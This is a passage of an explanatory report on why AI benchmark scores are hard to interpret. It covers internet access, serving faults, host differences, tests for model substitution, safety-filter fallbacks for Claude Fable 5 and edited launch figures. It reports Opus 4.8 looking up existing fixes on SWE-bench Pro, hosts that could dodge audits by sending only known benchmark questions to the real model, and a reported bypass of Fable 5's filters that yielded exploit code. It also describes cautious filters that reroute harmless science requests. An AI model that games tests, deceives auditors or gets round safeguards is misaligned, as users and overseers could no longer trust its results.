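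An agent's score also depends on what it can access from its machine. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, checked how models had solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs. It found that in 63% of the successful runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' revision history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

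Here the restricted set-up gives a better estimate of what a customer would get than the set-up with internet access, which produces higher scores. Programmers normally have internet access, but they cannot look up the fix for a new bug when nobody has written it yet.

Computing power can also limit an agent in more ordinary ways. An agent may need to compile a program or run its tests, and a correct solution can fail if the machine has too little memory. A time limit can also make a slow model fail. When OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on ExploitGym, which involves turning software flaws into working attacks, it removed the usual six-hour limit. It reported that this made little difference because both models were fast enough, but a slower model might have gained more.

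Limited hardware can change which model an evaluator tests. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics chip. It ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in the Codex harness, and saved confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files. To fit the model onto the hardware, the developers removed some of its parts and stored others at much lower precision. One ARC-AGI-3 submission also switched to a different set of weights after six hours. Someone who downloads the original Qwen model and runs it in Codex will therefore not have the system that earned the score.

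## Is the model served today the one that was tested?

The model served today may not be the one that was tested. A developer can point a model's name to a new checkpoint, edit the system prompt or lower the default reasoning effort. A hosting company can compress the weights or run faulty serving software. Outsiders can often detect such a change by comparing samples of the model's replies, but they usually can't tell what caused it.

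### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the developer means to keep fixed. An alias is a name that the developer can switch from one version to another. Aliases suit customers who want improvements without editing their software, but a score for an alias means little without a date.

Arena sometimes adds a date to the provider's model name. In February 2026 it listed OpenAI's "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210". In March it renamed an older version of xAI's image model to "grok-imagine-image (20260207)" and gave the plain name to the current default. Anyone who had noted a score for "grok-imagine-image" in February would have found a different model under that name in March.

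The differences can be large. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes their result and criticises this study and similar ones for not stating how small a change they could have detected.

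Asking for a snapshot avoids this problem only while the developer still offers that snapshot, and it doesn't protect against faults in the serving software.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of a changing model, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the two snapshots, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal".

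All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the favoured guess had changed.

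Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the combined set, GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it got about half of them right.

The March score could have come from a simple shortcut rather than real skill. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that rejected those numbers and called all the others prime would have scored about 84%. The two results are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor, to prevent such shortcuts, had left out numbers with a factor below 30, a group that includes about 95% of the composites in this range.

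The study's other mathematics task, counting the happy numbers in a short interval, is harder to pass by guessing. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Chen and colleagues tried both tasks with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, with step-by-step instruction | 84.0% | 51.1% |
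| Prime or composite, direct question | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, with step-by-step instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, direct question | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The March version of GPT-4 did much better on happy-number questions only when it wrote out its reasoning. The June version did not follow the instruction to do so, and the average reply fell from 2,163.5 characters to 10. Chance cannot explain the drop, because GPT-4 gave a different answer in June to 67.6% of the questions, whereas asking the same version again changed its answer only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time in the study.

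This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, that the study showed a change in behaviour but did not show a loss of capability. The June version might have counted happy numbers well if the prompt had got it to write out the steps. The study also provides no evidence for the popular theory that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that the team was not suggesting this.

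The distinction matters less to a customer whose software relied on the old prompt, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. A benchmark score measures behaviour under a particular prompt, so the March score was wrong for June users even if the ability was still there. Customers could avoid the change by requesting the March snapshot by name, but OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months at the time.

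### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse or less consistent. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account:

- A routing error related to the context window (the amount of text a model can take in) affected some requests to Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
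- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output as the model generated it. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, disturbed the step that selects the likeliest next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in a status page update, *Model output quality* (2025). The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. In each case, Anthropic was serving the model customers had asked for, but the software did not run it properly.

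Anthropic's tests did not catch the faults in time. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy.

An ordinary benchmark could easily miss such a fault. Suppose the routing error made a correct answer 20 percentage points less likely. Even in the worst hour, it would have lowered Sonnet 4's average score by only 0.16 × 20, or 3.2 points. For a model that normally scores 80% on a 198-question test, one run has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 3.2-point drop could easily be chance.

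People using the model for long tasks would have been more likely to notice, because long tasks involve more requests and one bad reply can spoil the rest of the task. If the system routed each request independently, an agent that made 20 requests during the worst hour had a 97% chance (1 − 0.84^20) of hitting the fault at least once.

### Changed defaults in Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude returned in spring 2026, this time mostly about the coding product Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes, two of which were deliberate changes the company later regretted.

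On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. A message in the product explained the change, but most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, then set the default to extra high for the new Opus 4.7 and high for its other models. A Claude Code score reported "at default settings" could therefore have been measured at medium, high or extra high effort, depending on the model and the date.

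On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to reduce computing costs. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued working but no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, much like GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC Prize's standard harness. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

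On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction telling Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to write short final replies. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

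Anthropic's tests again did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated internal experiments made the memory bug harder to find, one by hiding it in most sessions. Many employees had also been using a version of Claude Code built for testing new features. Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public version and to test every system prompt change on each model.

None of the three changes affected the API. A researcher who benchmarked Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have found nothing wrong, while people using the same model in Claude Code were getting worse results.

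### The same open weights on different hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep the file, so the weights cannot change silently. But most people use large open models through hosting companies, each with its own chips, software and settings. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation in these models' scores.

Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA-Diamond covered 15 hosts for the Chinese model GLM-4.6, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. It found other ordinary faults besides truncated answers. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA answers, and several hosts did not allow that many, so Epoch AI left them out of that test.

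A model's score can depend as much on the interface as on the host. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts imitate.

Artificial Analysis compared companies hosting gpt-oss-120b and scored Microsoft's Azure at only 80%. Willison recounts that Microsoft found its old serving software had ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request had used medium effort. In a personal blog post, *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports that Amazon's Bedrock service also did badly, trailing the leading host by 6.3 points on GPQA, but notes later improvements. A different host came first on each of the three benchmarks the post mentions.

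Hosts can also deliberately compress a model's weights, storing each number with fewer bits to save memory and money. This method, called quantization, often has little effect on scores. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested five models and copies compressed to 8 bits. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. The smaller Llama 3 8B lost more on the mathematics test MATH, falling from 20.4% to 15.2%. Heavier compression, such as to 4 bits, may lower scores more.

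### How Moonshot tests its hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, began testing the versions hosted by other companies because users kept reporting odd benchmark results. Its tool-use test sends 4,000 recorded requests to a host and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as it does on Moonshot's own API, and whether the calls are in a valid form.

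vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly the same model can do in a different set-up. On Moonshot's API, Kimi K2 made 1,286 successful tool calls. An engineer then ran the downloadable version on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and got 218. There were three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model its turn has begun, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
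- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and Kimi's formatting template copied the list into the prompt as text.
- vLLM discarded usable tool calls if their identifiers differed slightly from Kimi's official format.

After fixes by Moonshot and changes to the set-up, about 1,000 calls succeeded. Another 318 failed, partly because the model tried to use tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's API has a component that prevents this, but vLLM did not. A score from Moonshot's API therefore depends partly on software that does not come with the weights.

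Moonshot summarises how closely a host's tool use matches its own with an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls made where the official API also made one. Recall is the share of the official API's tool calls that the host reproduced. The repaired vLLM set-up had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 85.2%, which gives an F1 of 83.6%. Moonshot uses 73% as its threshold for similarity. A threshold of 100% would be impractical because the model's choices vary between runs. Some hosts scored as low as about 50% in earlier tests, according to the blogger Chaudhary, though hosts have since improved.

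A host can also produce valid tool calls but make too few of them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from 15 November 2025 list 1,958 tool calls for Kimi K2 Thinking on the official API and 1,703 on the host Fireworks. All the calls from both were valid, so a format check alone would have missed the 13% difference.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the programme's expansion to six checks in 2026. They cover settings, images, tool use, coding and long mathematical answers. Long answers can reveal compression damage that short tests miss. Moonshot also found that many of the odd results came from users choosing unsuitable sampling settings, and its API now enforces the recommended temperature. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

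Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when rival hosts look unreliable. But it has published most of the tests, and the vLLM engineer's experience supports its main complaint.

Evaluators cannot always avoid the problem by using the developer's own service. Epoch AI notes that those with private questions may prefer a third-party host with better data security. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, using such hosts may make open models look further behind closed ones than they are.

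One solution is to list each host's version of a model as a separate entry. Arena did this in September 2025 with ByteDance's image model Seedream 4, listing "Seedream-4-2k" for ByteDance's official service and "Seedream-4-fal" and "Seedream-4-high-res-fal" for versions on the hosting platform fal.ai. In August 2026, it instead switched the source of the scores for two entries for the image model Cosmos3 from fal.ai to the model's native service. It kept the entries' names, so only readers of Arena's changelog would know that the scores before and after that date came from different hosts.

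### How Model Equality Testing works

An outsider who suspects a change could rerun a benchmark, but a benchmark reduces each reply to right or wrong and discards the rest of the information. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the replies themselves. Their method has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
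2. The auditor collects an average of ten replies per prompt from the API, and as many from a reference copy of the model with the same settings.
3. Software compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character.
4. The software combines these counts into a distance between the two samples.
5. It compares this distance with the distances that arise by chance between two samples from the reference model.

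If S is the average share of matching positions, the distance is

distance = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API)

Suppose that, on average, two replies from the reference match at 30% of positions, two replies from the API match at 40%, and a reply from the reference matches one from the API at 25%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.20. If the API served the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

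Even if an API serves the reference model, the distance between its replies and the reference replies would rarely be exactly zero, because a model's replies vary. To find out how much distance chance can produce, the software draws two samples from the reference model, measures the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The auditor reports a difference only if the API's distance is larger than nearly all of these. With a 1% limit, an API that serves the reference model has at most a one in a hundred chance of failing any single test.

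Gao and colleagues also allowed for harmless differences in precision. They compared each API with two references, the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version, and counted a failure only if the API differed from both. This cannot add false alarms, because an API that serves either version still has at most a 1% chance of failing the comparison with that version, but it makes real changes harder to detect.

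In trials with known changes, such as compression or a hidden watermark, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with ten replies per prompt. It nearly always detected the replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it detected some swaps only about 75% of the time.

### Eleven of 31 services failed

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity failed with all four models, Amazon with three, Groq with two, and Fireworks and Replicate with one each. Every service from Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed.

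Chance is a very unlikely explanation. The researchers repeated each test ten times and failed a service only if at least half the repeats found a difference. By a cautious calculation, 31 honest services would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average. Even the most expensive audit cost less than a dollar.

Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclose this connection and say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publication. They also released their software and data so others can check the results.

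A failed test does not show the cause. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity might have substituted another model, or it might have run the correct weights at a lower temperature than the one requested. A lower temperature makes replies more alike, and these replies were unusually alike. In one example, three continuations of the same text all named the same publisher and year, while three from the original weights did not.

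A service that fails the test is not necessarily worse. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were. A service can also pass with a changed model, as Together AI did when it had disclosed that it used quantization.

### Hosts that try to avoid detection

Model Equality Testing works best when a host treats every request the same way. A dishonest host could send only some requests to a cheaper model, and Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when this happened to 20% of requests. It also detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported. Cai and colleagues estimated chance variation by shuffling the two samples together, which can make the test less sensitive and may explain part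 of the difference.

Other text-based methods also have weaknesses. Software trained to recognise a model's style distinguished compressed models from the originals with accuracy close to 50%, which is about chance. Asking a model for its name seldom reveals its size or precision, and a system prompt can make it give the wrong name. A host can easily defeat a rerun of a known benchmark by recognising the questions and sending only those to the real model.

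Log probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each token, are much more revealing than its text output, but many services do not provide them. They also vary slightly between chips and software versions, and the auditor needs a copy of the weights for comparison. Hardware that certifies which program it is running could give stronger evidence, but only if the host agrees to use it.

Researchers have since improved the tests that need only text. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for hosts that substitute another model for only some replies, by checking for individual replies that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to produce. Partial substitution leaves a few replies that stand out, whereas an unusual temperature or system prompt on an honest host tends to shift all the replies a little.

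The prompt also makes a great difference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether an auditor could detect a host that used 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit ones. If the host does this for a share ε of requests, and each substituted reply has a chance q of giving it away, the auditor will miss every sign with probability of about e^(−εqm) after m requests. To keep that probability below δ, the auditor needs

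m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

With a prompt that allowed many different replies, the test's detection rate, q, was 0.42 for a small Qwen model. If the host used compressed weights for 10% of requests, an auditor would need about 72 requests for a 95% chance of detecting the compression at least once. The auditor would probably need more to accuse the host with any confidence, because the test also has a false-alarm rate of about 0.05. With a prompt that allowed little variety, q was only 0.06, barely above that false-alarm rate.

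Detecting a completely different model is easier. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge and is meant for checking resellers, which have an incentive to charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. In tests on 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 comparisons, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

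KBF works with closed models because it uses the developer's official API as the reference, so it cannot reveal whether the developer has changed the model behind that API. An auditor can check for such a change by using Model Equality Testing to compare current replies with older ones from the same API, provided someone saved enough of them. Evaluators can make this possible by saving a few hundred replies, with the prompts and settings, on the day of a benchmark run.

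## What does a score mean when safety filters can reroute a request?

When safety filters can reroute a request, a score measures two models together with the filter that chooses between them. Since June 2026, people who ask Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about certain subjects may get their answer from a less capable model. Evaluators can accept the other model's answers, count the blocked tasks as failures, or leave those tasks out. On one science benchmark, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th when blocked tasks were counted as failures instead of accepting the other model's answers.

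### One set of weights under two names

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers. These are separate AI systems that screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor).

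If a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the app tells the user. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Anthropic had set the filters to be cautious, and for the time being most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, would fall back to Opus 4.8.

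Anthropic's scores for the two configurations are almost equal on tests that rarely trigger the filters. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on the software repair test SWE-bench Pro, and Fable 5 scored 80%. Both scored 85.0% on the computer-use test OSWorld-Verified. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, the system card gives a score only for Mythos 5. Anthropic labels the columns clearly, but a reader who knows that the two configurations share the same weights could wrongly expect Fable 5 to do as well on science questions.

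### Limits that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a filter for requests about developing leading language models, such as building the systems used to train them. This filter made the answers less effective instead of passing the requests to Opus. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces Anthropic's list of methods, including changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the filter to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

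AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguards visible. By 11 June it had revised the system card, which now describes a fallback to Opus for these requests too. According to a forum post by frb, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build well because users can probe it for weaknesses, and that an invisible one can be narrower and interfere with fewer harmless requests.

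A filter that affected 0.03% of traffic would hardly have changed a model's score on a general benchmark. But a test of machine-learning engineering might consist largely of requests that trigger the filter. Its evaluators would then have recorded deliberately weakened answers as Fable 5's best work, and they could not have discovered the error from their logs. With a visible fallback, they can at least count the affected tasks.

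### Scoring a task the model did not answer

Let f be the share of tasks that the filter reroutes. Then

system score = (1 − f) × main model's score on the tasks it keeps + f × fallback model's score on the rerouted tasks

Suppose the filter reroutes 10% of tasks, the main model solves 80% of those it keeps, and the fallback model solves 60% of the rest. The system scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60, or 78%. The score would be 72% if the evaluator counted the rerouted tasks as failures, and 80% if the evaluator left them out.

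Evaluators of Fable 5 handled rerouted requests differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before its release, turned on the fallback to Opus and included Opus's answers in the score. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, and ranked first. Opus contributed to about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, with 9% of tasks falling back to Opus. Fable 5's score on the remaining tasks was between 48% ((53 − 9)/0.91), if Opus got all of the fallback tasks right, and 58% (53/0.91), if Opus got them all wrong. Opus alone scored less than 46% on the whole test, so Fable 5 probably did outperform it, unless the filter left Fable 5 with easier questions.

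*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how other evaluators handled rerouted requests. Vals AI published two scores, one that included Opus's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. For Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the team separated the tasks Fable 5 had completed alone from those in which Opus took part. They had to search the logs to do this, because Claude Code recorded each model switch as a separate event and not in the answer.

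ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep requests and answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private questions.

The formula needs each model's score on the tasks it handled, and overall averages can be a poor substitute. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5 with fallback. The filter rerouted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. With the overall averages, the formula predicts 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9%, which is 2.6 points above the measured score.

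If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the trials it kept, the entire 3.7-point gap between them came from the 20.9% of trials that were rerouted. On those trials, the system would have scored about 18 points lower than Mythos 5 (3.7/0.209), although Opus trailed Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points overall. The rerouted tasks may have been the ones on which Mythos 5 had its largest advantage. Opus also had to take over work that another model had begun, which may be harder than starting afresh. With only 445 trials, chance could also explain much of the difference.

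### Why a small average can hide a large effect

Suppose 5% of a company's requests are about biology, and the filter reroutes all of these and no others. If the main model solves 80% of its tasks and the fallback model solves 60%, the average score is 79%. But the company's biologists get 60%, and everyone else gets 80%.

Fable 5's filters produced this kind of clustering. The shares below are all from tests of the June version.

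| Test | Subject | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | office work | 2% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 9% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 21% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam | long tasks for agents | about 35% of tasks |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | at least 38% of questions |
| ExploitBench | attacks on a browser's software | 99% of attempts |
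| ProgramBench | rebuilding compiled programs | 100% of tasks |

Artificial Analysis measured the 2% for office work. The figure for GPQA Diamond follows from two Vals AI scores. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus's answers counted and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so Opus must have correctly answered 37.62% of all the questions. If Opus also got a few wrong, the filter rerouted about 40%. On the overall Vals Index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a biochemist could not have told from the overall score how often Fable 5 would decline to answer.

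The published shares are also hard to compare because they count different things. Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% is a share of sessions, while Artificial Analysis' 8% is a share of tasks. When Artificial Analysis tested the successor model, Fable 5.1, in September, it reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens. A fallback model can take part in many tasks and still write little of the text, so the 4% figure does not show that fallbacks had halved since June.

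The result of a long task may reflect work by both models. In ExploitBench, the filters triggered after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 had already done some of the work. Shared work also makes the results for Agents' Last Exam hard to reconcile. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus took part, with a combined pass rate of 22.0%. These rates are consistent only if Opus took part in about 15% of tasks, not 35%. The evaluators probably grouped the tasks differently for different figures.

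### The suspension in June and the new filter in July

Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them.

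Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling the model. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the return of Fable 5 the next day.

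Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Customers were therefore using a different system under the same name, although Anthropic announced no change to the model's weights.

Scores on two coding benchmarks fell sharply. BridgeBench's debugging score reportedly dropped from 86.2 to 25.9. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on its software engineering test, APEX-SWE, fell about 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of that drop came from diagnosing faults using a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score for connecting pieces of software fell by only two points, and the score on Mercor's test of professional office work barely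 changed, at 43.3% against 43.6%.

Arena, by contrast, reportedly found little overall change. This is compatible with BridgeBench's result, because a debugging test consists of the kind of requests the new classifier tends to flag, while Arena's visitors ask about all kinds of subjects. Suppose the new filter rerouted an extra 5% of Arena's requests to Opus, and Opus won 45% of those battles where Fable 5 would have won 55%. Fable 5's overall win rate would fall by half a percentage point, or about 3.5 rating points. Arena could not reliably detect a change that small even with several thousand votes.

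Fable 5's BridgeBench score fell so far that it suggests many requests ended in refusals that counted as failures. If Fable 5 did as well as before on the tasks it could still answer, the filter would have had to block 70% of all tasks to produce a score of 25.9. If Opus had answered the blocked requests, it would have had to do very badly to lower the score that much. A customer with the fallback to Opus turned on would probably have seen a smaller decline.

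On 12 July Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on its Code, Vision, Document and Search leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, but it was probably that the June votes were for a system with different filters, and pooling them with later votes would have repeated the problem LMSYS had with its two versions of GPT-4. The changelog entry does not mention the main Text leaderboard, where votes from both periods may still count.

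The filters changed again on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The 55.56% on GPQA Diamond is therefore probably out of date, but nobody can use the 85% figure to correct it, because the benchmark also has many chemistry questions.

Artificial Analysis' score for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 53.3% in June to 55.5% by September. Fewer fallbacks to Opus could explain some of the increase, but they could explain all of it only if Fable 5 beat Opus by about 24 points on the rerouted questions, compared with its overall lead of about seven points.

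### The app and the developer interface

When a request is flagged in Anthropic's apps, Opus answers it automatically. The main API by default blocks the request and returns a reason for the refusal, but developers can turn on an automatic fallback or write their own code to try another model. Vals AI's lower score is therefore closer to what a developer would get with the default settings, and its higher score is closer to what an app user would get.

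Some safeguards exist only in the consumer app. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely addressed this by changing the app's system prompt. A researcher who tests the model through the API, without that system prompt, will not see the improvement.

The same question arose when the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote before the US midterm elections. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, published by NPR in November 2026, reported that 14% of all the chatbots' answers in October were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of Claude's. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that its results on the web interface were comparable.

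Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since voters use the app and the app may have instructions that the API lacks. But if the web results were comparable to the API results, the missing safeguards cannot explain most of the errors. Asking both interfaces the same questions on the same days, and publishing their error rates separately, would show whether the app makes fewer errors.

### Should a leaderboard rank systems or models?

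Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, complained that rankings that include Fable 5 with its fallback compare systems with single models. The counterargument is that users buy systems, so a score that leaves out the fallback would underrate the product. Someone who asks Fable 5 a chemistry question in the app, for example, gets Opus's answer.

Delangue's complaint is strongest where refusals are common. The fallback added almost 38 points to Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond. If a rival's model refuses a question and has no fallback, it scores zero on that question, even though its maker or a customer could easily send the question to a second model. A ranking of systems should give every company the same opportunity to use a fallback.

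However, rerouting requests to Opus, the weaker model, tends to lower Fable 5's score compared with an unfiltered run, as it did on Terminal-Bench. The combined score is unfair mainly to rivals that refuse questions, and much less so to rivals that answer everything.

The Decoder notes that rerouted requests still count towards the user's bill, so a fair comparison of products should include their cost. The argument that a score can include the fallback because users buy systems is weaker when the user is a developer, because the API does not turn the fallback on by default.

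Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists Fable 5.1 as "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback", so readers can see that the score is combined. But they cannot tell from the label whether the fallback model that answered was Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

Evaluators who want to rank the models themselves can limit the comparison to tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, provided that they rescore every rival on the same tasks. Otherwise, Fable 5 could gain or lose because the filter had removed unusually hard or easy tasks. Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable 5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 22.8% to 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, and by 22.0% to 24.0% on a set that also included the tasks Opus had helped with.

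## Can a reader trace a published score to the run that produced it?

A reader can usually trace a published score only part of the way to its run. A launch table or leaderboard normally names the model and the benchmark, but readers seldom get the run's settings, date and raw answers. The score can also change after publication. OpenAI altered its figures on five benchmarks within hours of publishing the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then restored some of the old ones, and the post does not list the changes.

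### The edits to the Astra launch post

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared copies of the post from an internet archive. The first five copies, the last from 3:11 p.m., gave the same hallucination rate. The sixth, from about 5:20 p.m., had new figures on five benchmarks. The table below shows the main changes, with the figures Forlini found on the evening of 4 September and those in a later version of the post.

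| Score | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept, evening | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
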